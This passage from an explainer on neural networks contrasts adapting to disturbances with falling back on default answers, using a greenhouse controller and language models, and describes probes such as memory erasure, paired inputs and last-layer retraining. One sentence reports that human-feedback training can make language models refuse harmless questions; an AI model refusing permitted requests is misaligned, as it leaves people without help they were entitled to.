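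Greater variety in the training data favours adaptation more than a larger network does. More training steps help up to a point and may then hurt. To test whether a network is adapting, researchers keep its parameters fixed and either delete its history or make it misleading. A controller that stops responding to a leaking roof when they erase its memory of the past few hours was adapting, whereas one that responds as before had the response stored in its parameters.

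### A default response that fails

A network that has none of these responses gives the answer that works best on average across the cases it can't tell apart. In Badhe and colleagues' example, a model describes a person born in 18th-century France as a peasant. That is a good guess for an unknown individual, and its expected loss is lower than that of confidently naming the wrong occupation. On a frosty evening, the greenhouse controller would default to its setting for an ordinary cool evening.

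A network relies mostly on defaults when it is small, has little data or trains briefly. At larger scale, defaults handle only rarer disturbances, but they don't disappear, because some disturbances are always rarer still. The default can be to hedge or decline to answer rather than make a confident mistake. Badhe and colleagues report that training language models on human feedback can make them do this on obscure questions, although it can also make them refuse harmless ones.

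Some apparent defaults come from how people run a model. Many systems choose each token only from the most probable candidates, for example the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the correct but rare answer has a 4% probability and falls outside that group, the system will never produce it. Someone who reads only the output would conclude that the model doesn't know the answer, so researchers should check the probability the model gives that answer before drawing this conclusion.

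To detect a default, they can present pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance. For the controller, a pair could be two evenings whose readings differ only in those that signal frost. For a language model, they could replace a little-known person's name with an invented one. If the output stays the same, the network isn't using the difference, but its earlier layers may still contain the information, as in the image classifiers that Hill and colleagues repaired by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. If retraining the controller's last layer on a balanced set of days makes it respond to frost, its earlier layers already detected frost and the original last layer didn't use that information.
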